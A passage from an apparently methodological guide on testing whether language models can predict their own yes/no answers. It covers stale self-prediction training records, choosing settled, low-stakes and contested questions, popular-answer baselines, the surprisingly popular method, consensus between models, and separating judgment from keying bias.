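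Zeng and colleagues also asked trained models to estimate how likely an edit was to change each other's answers. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Between Qwen and GPT-OSS, however, self-prediction had an advantage. The researchers concluded that general ability matters at least as much as whose behaviour a model is predicting, and that the gains they found are not good evidence of privileged access.

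This is consistent with the earlier finding that Llama and GPT-4o each predicted themselves best. A careful reader can judge whether a false hint is persuasive, just as GPT-4o could learn when Llama changes its answer after being asked "Are you sure?" A model's choice of the next country after Fiji is more arbitrary, so another model has less information for predicting it. Llama may also have had a small advantage in predicting itself that Qwen's greater ability outweighed.

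### When the record goes out of date

The examples used to train a model to predict its own answers usually come from answers it gave before training. But training changes the same network that produces the answers, so the examples may no longer match the model's answers by the time it has learned them.

Suppose a model gives consistent answers to 100 yes/no items, and a tester trains it to predict those answers. As a side effect, the training changes its answers to 15 of the items. If the model has memorised the record, it describes its former self on those 15 items. A tester who scores it against the record will report 100% accuracy, and will discover the problem only by asking all the items again. The result would be different if the model worked out its current answer each time:

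| How the model predicts | Match with old answers | Match with new answers | Correct on the 15 changed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| It repeats the record | 100% | 85% | 0 |
| It works out its current answer | 85% | 100% | 15 |

Training can also make the predictions look better than they are. Suppose the model's yes rate for the hot dog question is 0.3, so a prediction of "no" matches a fresh answer 70% of the time. If training on that prediction lowers the yes rate to 0.05, the same "no" will match 95% of the time because the answers have become easier to predict, even though the model is no better at predicting. To detect this, the tester can score the model's old predictions, or an outsider's, against the new answers. If those scores rise as much as the model's own, the gain comes from the changed answers.

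Blandfort and Pawar measured the effects of such training with yes/no questions in 151 categories. They showed a model several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 similar ones it would answer with yes. In training, the correct reply was the number they had measured. They then compared its predictions with the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when "yes" endorses it than when "no" does. For example, a model that endorses seeking power in 60% of questions where "yes" endorses it and in 40% of questions where "no" does would have a gap of 0.2. They chose this measure because it differs between models much more than the rate of yes answers does.

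The table gives correlations on 40 categories that were not in the training, and the average change in the gap itself:

| Model | Before training, with its own gaps | After training, with its new gaps | After training, with its old gaps | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
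| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models predicted their own answers better after training. Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, as one would expect if it relied on an out-of-date record of itself. Blandfort and Pawar say that the predictions of Llama, which changed the most, also partly describe its old behaviour, but the figures in their table suggest the opposite. Correlations can hide this problem. If training raised every gap by 0.27, predictions that matched the old gaps would all be 0.27 too low but would still correlate perfectly with the new gaps.

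Training also made some models more typical. On DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about loans, jobs and parole, the correlation between Llama's description of itself and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But the cross-model mean, which doesn't depend on anything Llama reports, also predicted its behaviour better, by 0.13, so only the remaining 0.09 might reflect self-knowledge. This remainder was positive for all four models, from 0.06 to 0.29, but the models didn't improve consistently on other evaluations. When Blandfort and Pawar instead trained Llama on properties of single replies, as in *Looking Inward*, the remainder was about zero.

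If training changes the model's answers, one remedy is to record the trained model's answers, train the original model again on the new record, and repeat until training no longer changes the answers. Gemma nearly reached this point after one round. The problem may also be small when the training is light. Zeng and colleagues found no significant difference between updating the labels during training and keeping the original ones. Because yes/no items are quick to check, the tester can ask every item again after training and report accuracy separately for those whose answers changed.

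## Which yes/no questions belong in a question bank?

A self-prediction test can detect self-knowledge only on questions where the model's answer isn't obvious to others. Questions with settled answers rarely qualify. Low-stakes and contested questions qualify more often, but they have other problems.

| Kind | Good items | Poor items |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Do whales breathe air? Is 17 an odd number? Is Lima the capital of Peru? | Is a tomato a fruit? (yes in botany, no in cooking) Is coffee bad for you? (it depends how much) Is 7,387 a prime number? (an error may just be bad arithmetic) |
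| Low-stakes | Is a hot dog a sandwich? Is autumn better than spring? Should toilet paper hang over the front of the roll? | Did you enjoy your last holiday? (a model takes no holidays) Is chocolate tastier than cardboard? (everyone agrees) Should I quit my job? (a lot depends on it) |
| Contested | Is it wrong to eat meat? Is the death penalty ever justified? Should people be free to sell a kidney? | Is corruption wrong? (nearly everyone agrees) Is the president doing a good job? (which president, and when?) Is progress worth the price? (too vague) |

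### What each kind contributes

Questions with settled answers mainly check the procedure. If a model answers "no" to "Do whales breathe air?", or writes a paragraph instead of one word, the prompt, the scoring code or the model's handling of the format is probably at fault. A few dozen of these questions are enough, because if a model breaks the format on one question in ten, thirty questions will produce at least one failure 96% of the time.

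Too many settled items can hide a real difference between how well a model and an outsider predict the model's answers. Suppose the model predicts its own answers to 100 other items with 80% accuracy, and the outsider predicts them with 70% accuracy. If the tester adds 100 settled items that both get right, the scores become 90% and 85%, and the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5. The tester should report settled items separately.

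Answers to low-stakes questions are more likely to reflect a model's own habits. Developers train assistants to handle political and moral questions in certain ways, but they have little reason to train a position on toilet paper. However, the model may have no clear leaning on such questions. If its yes rate is 0.5, nobody can predict a single answer with better than 50% accuracy.

Contested questions can divide models over something more substantial, but many models decline to take sides. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) quotes a reply about abortion in which Claude says it aims to stay neutral and offers factual information instead. A model could predict this reply just from how AI assistants usually treat abortion. The question also can't distinguish between two models that both stay neutral.

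Models often give neutral answers when they have the option, and a forced choice hides this indifference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) had 24 models compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference", they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

The neutral options also helped identify firmer preferences. The researchers ranked the values by the choices each model made when it could have stayed neutral, then compared that ranking with the model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.7, up from about 0.2 when both rankings came from forced choices. A tester could offer "neither" in a pilot and see which items still get a yes or no. But the neutral option should stay in the final test if users would normally get a neutral reply.

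Answers to contested items may also be less consistent. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found that chat models answered more consistently on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. Across related questions on the same topic, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. These models are now old, but testers may still need to take more samples for contested items.

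### Questions that divide people but not models

MoralChoice, a survey for language models, was an early attempt to sort questions by how clear their answers are. Its scenarios each offer two possible actions (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, 2023). In a low-ambiguity scenario, which resembles a settled item, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In a high-ambiguity scenario, which resembles a contested item, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

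For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 generated 1,142 scenarios, and the researchers removed duplicates and checked that the rest made sense. Three annotators then judged whether one action in each scenario was clearly preferable, and 687 passed by majority vote. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, used an older OpenAI model to generate 2,000 from them, and kept 680 after a similar check. They relied on how these scenarios were written to make them ambiguous and did not confirm it by vote.

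Most of the 28 models chose the common-sense action in the low-ambiguity scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But at least seven models strongly preferred to fake a foul in a basketball game, although the annotators had found fair play clearly better. In the ambiguous scenarios, though, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 often had firm preferences, mostly the same ones. The correlation between any two of the four was at least 0.75. For example, all four strongly preferred to refuse the mother's request.

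Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had caused this agreement. A question that divides people may not divide models, so the tester still has to measure whether models differ on questions labeled "contested".

MoralChoice also shows why refusals need their own category. When a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in a particular format, Scherrer and colleagues recorded a probability of 0.5 for each action. A model that always refused would then look the same as one that chose each action half the time. This matters for self-prediction because only the model that always refuses is predictable.

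### Generating low-stakes items

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models notice that someone has inserted text into their earlier replies. The experiment needed harmless preferences because a model might reject an inserted political position just because an assistant wouldn't normally take it, without noticing the tampering. A self-prediction test has a similar problem, since a model can predict its political answers from its knowledge of assistants in general.

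The researchers had GPT-5 write simple "this or that" questions and told it to avoid:

- politics and political ideology
- AI safety and alignment
- moral dilemmas and controversial ethical questions
- statements for evaluating a model's persona
- questions about the user's life
- factual questions with a correct answer

The prompt included examples such as "Tea or coffee?" and "Mountains or beaches?", and a list of subjects such as food, weather, board games, plants and materials. Another example, "Are you a morning person or a night owl?", suits a yes/no bank less well because a model can truthfully reply that it doesn't sleep.

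GPT-5 produced 3,000 questions, many of them near-duplicates. To find these, the researchers calculated the Jaccard similarity of pairs of questions, which is the number of distinct words the two questions share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. They dropped one question from each pair with a similarity above 0.7, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge pairs between 0.4 and 0.7.

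Word overlap can miss obvious duplicates. "Tea or coffee?" and "Would you rather drink a cup of coffee or tea?" share three of ten distinct words, so their similarity is only 0.3. A tester should also compare the options each question offers.

This left 1,519 questions, and a later addition brought the total to 1,527. GPT-5 then wrote seven versions of each, with phrases such as "If you had to choose" to discourage hedging. The researchers kept a question for a particular model only if the model made the same choice all seven times. They excluded every model with fewer than 327 such questions, which left eight of 22. Among these more consistent models, the number of questions kept ranged from 346 (23%) for DeepSeek V3 to 673 (44%) for Gemini 3 Flash.

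Trivial questions that fail the filter aren't necessarily coin tosses. If a model picks tea with probability 0.9 in every version, it will give the same answer all seven times with probability 0.9⁷ + 0.1⁷, or about 48%. A coin toss passes 1.6% of the time, so if all 1,527 questions were coin tosses, about 24 would pass. The filter therefore lets few coin tosses through but rejects many questions on which the model has a strong leaning. It also rejects a question if one of the seven replies ends without a clear choice.

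A self-prediction bank could instead use the looser limits on yes rates described earlier. But if the tester selects items separately for each model, the models get different banks and their scores are no longer comparable.

The questions would also need rewriting in yes/no form. "Tea or coffee?" could become "Is tea better than coffee?", but Huang and colleagues found that answers to such questions mix a model's judgment with its habits of saying yes or no.

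### Finding contested items

A tester can select questions from opinion surveys instead of generating them. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), a study of debates between language models, used questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection drawn from cross-national surveys. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each labelled the candidate questions as requests for an opinion or for facts about the respondent's life. Qian kept a question if at least two models labelled it a request for an opinion. Qian then removed questions that depended on an unstated country, which left 60, and drew 50 of those at random.

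Qian kept the statement "A university education is more important for a boy than for a girl" and excluded a question about recent foreign travel. The questions keep the surveys' exact wording, so the survey results still apply. But most of them have graded options such as "mostly agree", and turning them into yes/no items would weaken the link to those results.

Several of the 50 questions would not work in a bank meant to last. One is about confidence in "U.S. Presidential candidate Hillary Clinton", and another compares France's role in the world with its role ten years earlier. A third, about whether American aid to Egypt is mostly military or economic, is largely a question of fact.

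A question of opinion isn't necessarily contested, either. In one debate about the university statement, two models from different developers both began by completely disagreeing with it. Qian's filter checked only whether a question called for an opinion. That is enough to start a debate, but a question is contested only if informed people disagree about it.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FINEST*, filtered for disagreement directly. They wanted sensitive questions for evaluating models' replies in Korean. GPT-4 classified a question as uncontroversial if it met either of two conditions:

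- General morality, common sense or social norms give it a clear answer, as with whether senior officials should refrain from corruption.
- It asks for knowledge rather than an opinion, as with the difference between bisexuality and pansexuality.

A tester searching for contested questions can therefore also find settled ones among the rejects. The tester would still have to check them, because the second condition covers every factual question, including those experts disagree on.

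The remaining questions had to meet six further criteria:

| Criterion | A question that fails it |
|---|---|
| It divides opinion among Koreans | Is payday lending good for workers who urgently need cash? |
| It makes sense at any time | When can we stop wearing masks against COVID-19? |
| It needs no further context | Was the kiss scene in a particular television drama impressive? |
| It needs little knowledge of current affairs | Going by one politician's remarks, did the last government divide men and women? |
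| It needs no expertise | Will Korean house prices soar as New Zealand's have? |
| It is concrete | Should one value honour more than money? |

The first criterion depends on the country, so testers in other countries would have to reapply it. Payday lending might be a good contested item in the United States.

Some questions that pass these criteria would still make poor yes/no items. One passing example states that defamation suits against YouTube channels are increasing, then asks whether regulation is necessary. A model's "no" could mean that regulation is unnecessary or that the suits may not be increasing.

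Models can sort questions quickly, but they don't always agree. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models label 514 questions on 15 features. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.57 overall but only 0.30 on how ambiguous a question was, so a single model's opinion on ambiguity is weak evidence. Using several labellers, preferably including people, is safer, and the tester can drop any question the labellers disagree on.

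### Questions that models avoid

The main experiment in *AI Revealed Preferences* tested which questions models prefer to answer. Each model saw pairs of questions, many from Quora, and had to choose one question from each pair and answer it. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that called for ethical judgments or recommendations. Among the questions written by people, the models preferred requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem.

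The researchers also estimated the effect of individual features with Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. A question rated d points above another has a probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of being the model's choice. The scores below compare a question that has the feature with an otherwise similar one at the baseline level:

| Feature of the question | Elo difference | Chance that the model chooses it |
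|---|---|---|
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |

Contested items often call for ethical judgments, and many people will dislike an honest answer to one. If models decline to answer the kinds of question they avoided in this experiment, most of the missing answers in a yes/no bank will be on contested items. The experiment doesn't show that they would decline, because they could always choose another question instead.

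*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a survey comparison, excluded eight questions because at least one model had not answered them. Most were about controversial topics or specific institutions, and four were also among the questions human respondents most often left unanswered.

Dropping unanswered items can make a model look better at predicting its own answers. Suppose a bank has 50 low-stakes items and 50 contested ones, and two models each correctly predict 95% of their answers to the low-stakes items and 70% of their answers to the contested ones. The first model answers everything and scores 82.5%. The second declines 30 of the contested items, which the tester drops, and it scores 87.9% on the remaining 70 items. Its score is higher only because it was scored on fewer contested items.

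The tester should instead keep these items, count "neither" as an answer, and report how often it occurs for each kind of item. The tester also needs a rule for replies that combine an answer with a caveat. *Jagged Judges* (2026) rates hedging from 1, for a direct reply, to 5, for one in which a clear position is hard to find. On a scale like this, a "yes" with one small caveat gets a 2 and can count as a yes, while a reply that gets a 5 belongs under "neither".

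### Writing the items

Many bad items are easy to spot once the tester knows what to look for. These rules cover the most common problems:

- Make only one claim. A model may answer "no" to "Is nuclear power safe and cheap?" because it considers nuclear power dangerous or because it considers it expensive, and the answer doesn't show which.
- State the country and date if the answer depends on them. A model asked about "the government" has to guess which one, and it may guess differently when it answers the question and when it predicts its answer.
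- Avoid answers that change with the news. A prediction in June could be wrong about an answer from March only because something happened in between. Models also differ in how recent their training data is, so their answers may differ for the same reason.
- Don't assume that the model has a body or a life story. "Did you sleep well?" mostly tests whether the model points out that it doesn't sleep.
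- Don't ask about the answer itself. "Will you answer no to this?" has no correct reply, because "yes" wrongly predicts a no and "no" wrongly denies one. The prediction question makes it worse, since "this" could then refer to either question.
- Balance the expected yes and no answers within each kind. If the expected answer to every settled item is yes and to every contested item is no, a model can predict its answers by recognising the kind of item.

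Asking about a different fact is a better way to balance yes and no answers than inserting "not", because negation can change how a model answers. Even when the expected answers are balanced, the model's actual answers may not be, so the tester still needs to compare the predictions' accuracy with that of always predicting "yes" or always predicting "no", whichever is right more often.

### Sorting twelve candidates

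To sort a candidate, the tester can first check it against these rules, then ask whether informed people agree on the answer. If they do, the item is settled. If they don't, it is contested when the disagreement is about something important and low-stakes when little depends on it. For twelve candidates, the result might look like this:

| | Candidate | Decision | Expected answer or reason for dropping it |
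|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do spiders have eight legs? | Settled | Yes |
| 2 | Is Ottawa the capital of Canada? | Settled | Yes |
| 3 | Is cereal a soup? | Low-stakes | Probably no |
| 4 | Is a window seat better than an aisle seat? | Low-stakes | Probably yes |
| 5 | Is it wrong to keep wild animals in zoos? | Contested | Probably no |
| 6 | Should doctors be allowed to help terminally ill patients die? | Contested | Probably yes |
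| 7 | Would you choose a window seat over an aisle seat? | Drop | Duplicate of 4 |
| 8 | Is nuclear power safe and cheap? | Drop | Two claims |
| 9 | Should the government raise the retirement age? | Drop | No country or date |
| 10 | Is gold more expensive than it was a year ago? | Drop | Changes with the news |
| 11 | Did you have a good breakfast? | Drop | Assumes a body |
| 12 | Will you answer no to this? | Drop | No correct reply |

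The answers marked "probably" are guesses, which the tester should replace with survey results from a named population.

Some of the dropped candidates are worth repairing. Candidate 8 can become "Is nuclear power safe?", which is a usable contested item. The answer to its other half, "Is nuclear power cheap?", still depends on the country and the year. Naming a country in candidate 9 isn't enough to repair it, because people's answers may change once that country raises its retirement age.

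The six remaining items are not yet balanced, because the answer to both settled items is yes. Changing candidate 2 to "Is Toronto the capital of Canada?" balances them without using a negation.

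## What is the popular expected answer for, and how is it found?

The popular expected answer is a baseline for self-predictions that uses no information about the model under test. To find it, the tester first has to choose a population, such as the public or other AI models. The tester can also ask people what they expect an AI to say, which may match neither group's own answers.

### One question, three populations

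In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can stop it only by pushing a person off a bridge into its path. In the original trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead of five. In both cases, the utilitarian choice is to save the five.

| Population | Pull the lever? | Push the person? |
|---|---|---|
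| The public | Yes (77% of votes) | Yes less often; the majority answer needs a survey |
| Other AI models | Yes (seven of eight) | No (six of eight) |
| People asked what an AI would say | Yes | Probably yes |

The public figure comes from *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which lists about 8.5 million votes on the lever, though people who choose to vote aren't a representative sample. The model answers come from *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), in which one model declined to answer each question and only Gemini endorsed pushing. For the last row, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found that participants expected an AI to make utilitarian decisions. That finding supports only a "probably", because someone can expect an AI to be more utilitarian than a human and still expect it to refuse to push.

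The choice of population makes no difference in the lever case. In the footbridge case, a tester who relied on what people expect of an AI would predict "yes" for all eight models and be right about one.

The tester also has to ask what an AI *would* say rather than what it *should* say. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes experiments in which people judged it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, and another experiment in which there was no such difference. These results are about what people think is permissible, so they don't show what people think a chatbot would reply.

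### Three ways to find it

A survey is the most direct source for the public's answer, but it covers only one wording, one country and one date, and pollsters rarely ask about topics such as toilet paper. The two hot dog polls differed by nine percentage points, so the percentage of people who gave the popular answer is worth recording along with the answer.

To find the answer most popular among other models, the tester asks each of them the item and takes the majority answer, excluding the model under test. Suppose five models split three to two, with the tested model on the larger side. The other four are tied, so counting the tested model's vote would make the prediction correct only because it included the answer being predicted. Closely related models can leak the answer in a similar way, so Blandfort and Pawar, whose strongest predictor was the cross-model mean, also left out versions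 of the same model that differed only in their reasoning setting.

When there is no survey, the tester can ask people or a model to predict how a population would answer. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested two ways of doing this with GPT-4o-mini. They took 84 political questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each question and group, the model either answered twenty times as a member of the group or estimated the whole distribution of answers at once. The direct estimates were closer to the real distribution in 77.3% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. The simulated individuals agreed with each other far more than the real respondents did.

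*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports the same weakness, with models overestimating how common the main opinion in a group is. This often does no harm in a yes/no bank, because a model that predicts 90% "no" when the true figure is 60% still gives the right popular answer. It matters if the tester wants the share itself, for instance to find items on which the public is closely divided. The accuracy may come partly from memory, since the survey data came out seven months before GPT-4o-mini's training data ends.

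### Why record it first?

The tester should write down the popular expected answers before measuring the model. Suppose a model predicts 82% of its own answers correctly, and the popular answers of three populations match 85%, 80% and 74% of them. The model does worse than the first population's popular answers but better than the other two. A tester who chooses the population after seeing these results can therefore choose whether the model appears to beat the popular answers. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, recommends registering methods in advance for a similar reason.

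When an item has no survey data, knowing the model's answer may also bias a person's guess at the popular answer. For example, someone who already knows that the model prefers window seats may find it obvious that most people do too.

A usable entry for the hot dog question would be "American adults; no; 53% to 40%; YouGov, October 2025". The tester should choose a cutoff beforehand for nearly even splits and record those questions as having no clear popular answer.

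### When the popular answer is wrong

A settled item has a correct answer, but the public may not give it. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg.

Their method for recovering the right answer also asks each person what percentage of the others will say yes. It then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted.

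They explain why this works with an idealised crowd. Suppose everyone knows that 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 67% would say yes if it weren't. Nobody is sure which is the case, but before consulting their own memory they all give a 58% chance to its being the capital. Someone whose memory favours yes raises that chance to 2/3 and predicts a yes share of

2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67% ≈ 86%

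Someone whose memory favours no lowers the chance to 1/6 and predicts

1/6 × 95% + 5/6 × 67% ≈ 71%

Philadelphia isn't the capital of Pennsylvania, but 67% of respondents say it is. On average, they predict that 81% will say yes. "No" gets 33% of the votes instead of the predicted 19%, so the method picks "no".

Votes alone can't do this, and neither can votes combined with confidence. The researchers constructed a second case, about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is), in which the votes and everyone's confidence are identical:

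| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Prediction by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Prediction by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two cases. Across 490 items answered by real respondents, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. Most predicted splits in the general knowledge study were close to even, so the method had little chance to depart from the majority answer. MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* notes that if people have no idea what others think and guess 50–50, the method returns the majority answer.

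#### What carries over to models

The second question is useful for building a bank because it measures what people expect others to say, which can differ from what others actually say. If 45% of people answer yes to an item but the average prediction is 60%, the bank would record "no" if it used votes and "yes" if it used predictions. Only the vote describes the public's answers, but a model that has learned common beliefs about public opinion might match the prediction instead.

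The Philadelphia item also shows that the public and a capable model can differ on a settled item, since the public's answer is "yes" and a capable model should say "no". Weaker models may give the public's answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 open models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that they tended to favor better-known options over correct ones, most strongly on questions designed as traps.

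The inference that a surprisingly popular answer is true applies less well here. Some questions, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, have no correct answer to infer. The inference also needs respondents with different pieces of evidence, and twenty samples from one model all come from the same network.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, simulated four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. With two options, the surprisingly popular answer was right 79.94% of the time and the majority answer 85.13%. They suggest that capable models have less of the shared bias that the method corrects in people. But their simulated models make errors independently, so the simulation contains no shared bias to correct. The simulation also estimates what each model expects the others to answer from patterns in the answers, without asking for any predictions.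 The result is therefore little evidence of how the method would perform on questions that mislead most models in the same way. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that a related method beat its baselines on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

### The room left by consensus

If a model gives the popular answer on 85 of 100 items, always predicting the popular answer scores 85%, and knowledge of that particular model can add at most 15 points. If random variation in the answers limits even a perfect predictor to 95%, that knowledge can add at most 10 points.

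The total score hides how a predictor uses this room. Here are four predictors on the same 100 items:

| Predictor | Right on the 85 popular answers | Right on the 15 departures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the popular answer | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Self-predictions, first case | 77 | 9 | 86 |
| Self-predictions, second case | 85 | 1 | 86 |
| Always the opposite | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Both sets of self-predictions beat the popular answer by one point, so only the separate scores show how they differ. In the first set, the model correctly predicts 60% of its departures from the popular answer but also predicts eight that don't happen. In the second, it predicts almost none of its departures, because it nearly always predicts the popular answer.

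The score on departures is not useful by itself, because always predicting the opposite of the popular answer gets all of them right. Averaging the two accuracies, as balanced accuracy does for yes and no items, gives 75% in the first case, 53% in the second, and 50% for each fixed rule.

### How strongly do models agree?

Models often give the same answer as one another even when a question has no single right answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. For 28 of the prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. When asked just to pick a word, the models replied "serendipity" 46% of the time.

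Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which measures how unusual it is among the other models' answers:

surprisal = −log₂[(count + 1) / (N + V)]

The count is how often the other models gave that answer, N is their total number of answers, and V is the number of different answers that they and the tested model gave. Adding 1 to the count keeps the surprisal finite when no other model gave the answer. Suppose the other 104 models give 832 answers, of which 790 are "oak", and there are ten different answers in all. "Oak" has a surprisal of 0.09 bits, an answer that appeared four times has 7.4 bits, and one that no other model gave has 9.7 bits. Each extra bit means the answer is half as common. A model's score is the average surprisal of its answers.

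The same formula works for yes/no items. If 18 of 20 other models answer no and two answer yes, "no" has a surprisal of 0.21 bits and "yes" 2.87. When a model's average surprisal is low, the other models' answers already predict its own, so self-knowledge can add little to the prediction.

A model can have a high average because it consistently departs from the popular answer or because its answers vary randomly. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs, where other models usually chose cheddar and apple. Phi-4 had the highest score, 5.30 bits, but this fell to 3.32 when Parikh requested a temperature of zero, so much of it came from random sampling. A model could learn to predict consistent departures, but random ones mostly lower the noise ceiling.

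The census also shows how much the choice of population can matter. In 20 categories with comparable data on people, the top answer made up 69% of the models' replies but only 36% of people's first responses. When asked for a country, 66% of people named the United States, while the models did so in only 2 of 820 replies. The comparison is rough because the people were American students around 2004 who listed several examples instead of giving one. Yes/no questions leave much less room for such differences, since two populations with very different views can still both answer no to the hot dog question.

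Models' answers can change, so the record needs a date. Himmelreich asked GPT-4o the lever question twice, nine days apart, with the same prompt and model version, and its yes rate fell from 30% to 14%. The pool's most common answer seems steadier. Between July and the autumn of 2026, it changed in only two of the 31 categories that Parikh repeated with 41 models.

### Choosing departures without fooling oneself

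The tester finds departures from the popular answer by looking at the model's answers, so some departures are flukes. Suppose a model gives the popular answer 95% of the time on 90 items and 5% of the time on the other ten. With one sample per item, it will depart from the popular answer about 14 times. About 9.5 of these departures will match its usual answer to the item, and about 4.5 will be chance. A predictor that knows the model's usual answer to every item would therefore get only 68% of the departures right.

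The tester can fix this by choosing the departures from one batch of answers and scoring the predictions against a second batch. The flukes mostly disappear in the second batch, and the same predictor scores 95%.

The departures also can't be used alone for training. The right prediction for each of them is the opposite of the popular answer, so a model could learn to reverse the popular answer and get every prediction right without using any information about itself.

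### What agreement can hide

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement between models conceals self-knowledge. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers, to predict from the question alone whether a certain model would answer it correctly. One probe read that model's own network, and others read the networks of different models given the same question. The probes predicted whether the answer would be correct, not what it would be, and the models themselves weren't asked for predictions.

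The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics questions. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a question the model gets right higher than one it gets wrong. A probe that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

On the full question sets, probing a model's own network had no consistent advantage over probing another model's. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe that predicted whether Gemma would succeed also predicted Llama's success well.

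The researchers then scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They had trained the probes on all the questions to avoid the reversal problem. For facts, a model's own network now had an advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outsider's score and a perfect one. When they added the larger Qwen3 32B as an outsider, the advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUC and remained significant in seven of the nine. For mathematics, a model's own network still had no advantage.

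Ashuach and colleagues suggest that whether a model answers a factual question correctly depends on what that model has stored, while any model can detect the difficulty of a math problem from its text.

Part of the factual advantage could come from selecting disagreement items. A probe on Gemma's network that relies on signs of Gemma's own success will be wrong on exactly the questions where Llama's result is the opposite. Selection can't fully explain the advantage, because the same selection produced none in mathematics. But it makes a small gap on disagreement items weaker evidence than the same gap on a full set. The probes also read the networks directly, so a model could contain this information and still be unable to use it when asked for a prediction.

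## How much of a yes or no comes from the wording?

A model's yes or no depends on its habits of answering as well as its judgment, so it can predict its answer correctly without being able to predict its judgment. For example, if it answers "no" to "Is it wrong to eat meat?" just because it tends to say no, it only has to predict that tendency to get the answer right.

### Asking the question both ways

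A tester can separate judgment from habit by asking each question in two opposite wordings. Huang and colleagues did this throughout their study of moral judgments, which collected 1.1 million replies. The models read up to 105 short stories per language and answered questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and, in a separate prompt, "Was what Finn did right?" A question's keying is which of the two opposite terms it uses, here "wrong" or "right".

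Take "it was wrong" as the reference statement. Let q_p be the share of clear answers that support it when the question names "wrong" (the yeses), and q_np the share that support it when the question names "right" (the noes). Then

judgment: s = (q_p + q_np) / 2

keying bias: b = (q_p − q_np) / 2

Suppose a model says yes to "Was it wrong?" 50% of the time and no to "Was it right?" 72% of the time. Its judgment is s = (0.50 + 0.72)/2 = 0.61, so the model leans towards "wrong". Its keying bias is b = (0.50 − 0.72)/2 = −0.11. A tester who used only the first wording would think the model was evenly split, and one who used only the second would think it clearly judged the act wrong.

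The bias can also be read as the distance between 50% and the model's average rate of yes answers across the two opposite wordings. A model with no habit of favoring yes or no would average 50%, whatever its judgment, because each yes to one wording would come with a no to the other. This model answers yes 50% of the time to one wording and 28% to the other, an average of 39%, which is 11 points below that baseline.

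Two very different sets of predictions can be equally accurate about this model:

| | Yes to "Was it wrong?" | Yes to "Was it right?" | s | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured answers | 50% | 28% | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| Predictions that capture only the judgment | 61% | 39% | 0.61 | 0 |
| Predictions that capture only the habit | 39% | 39% | 0.50 | −0.11 |

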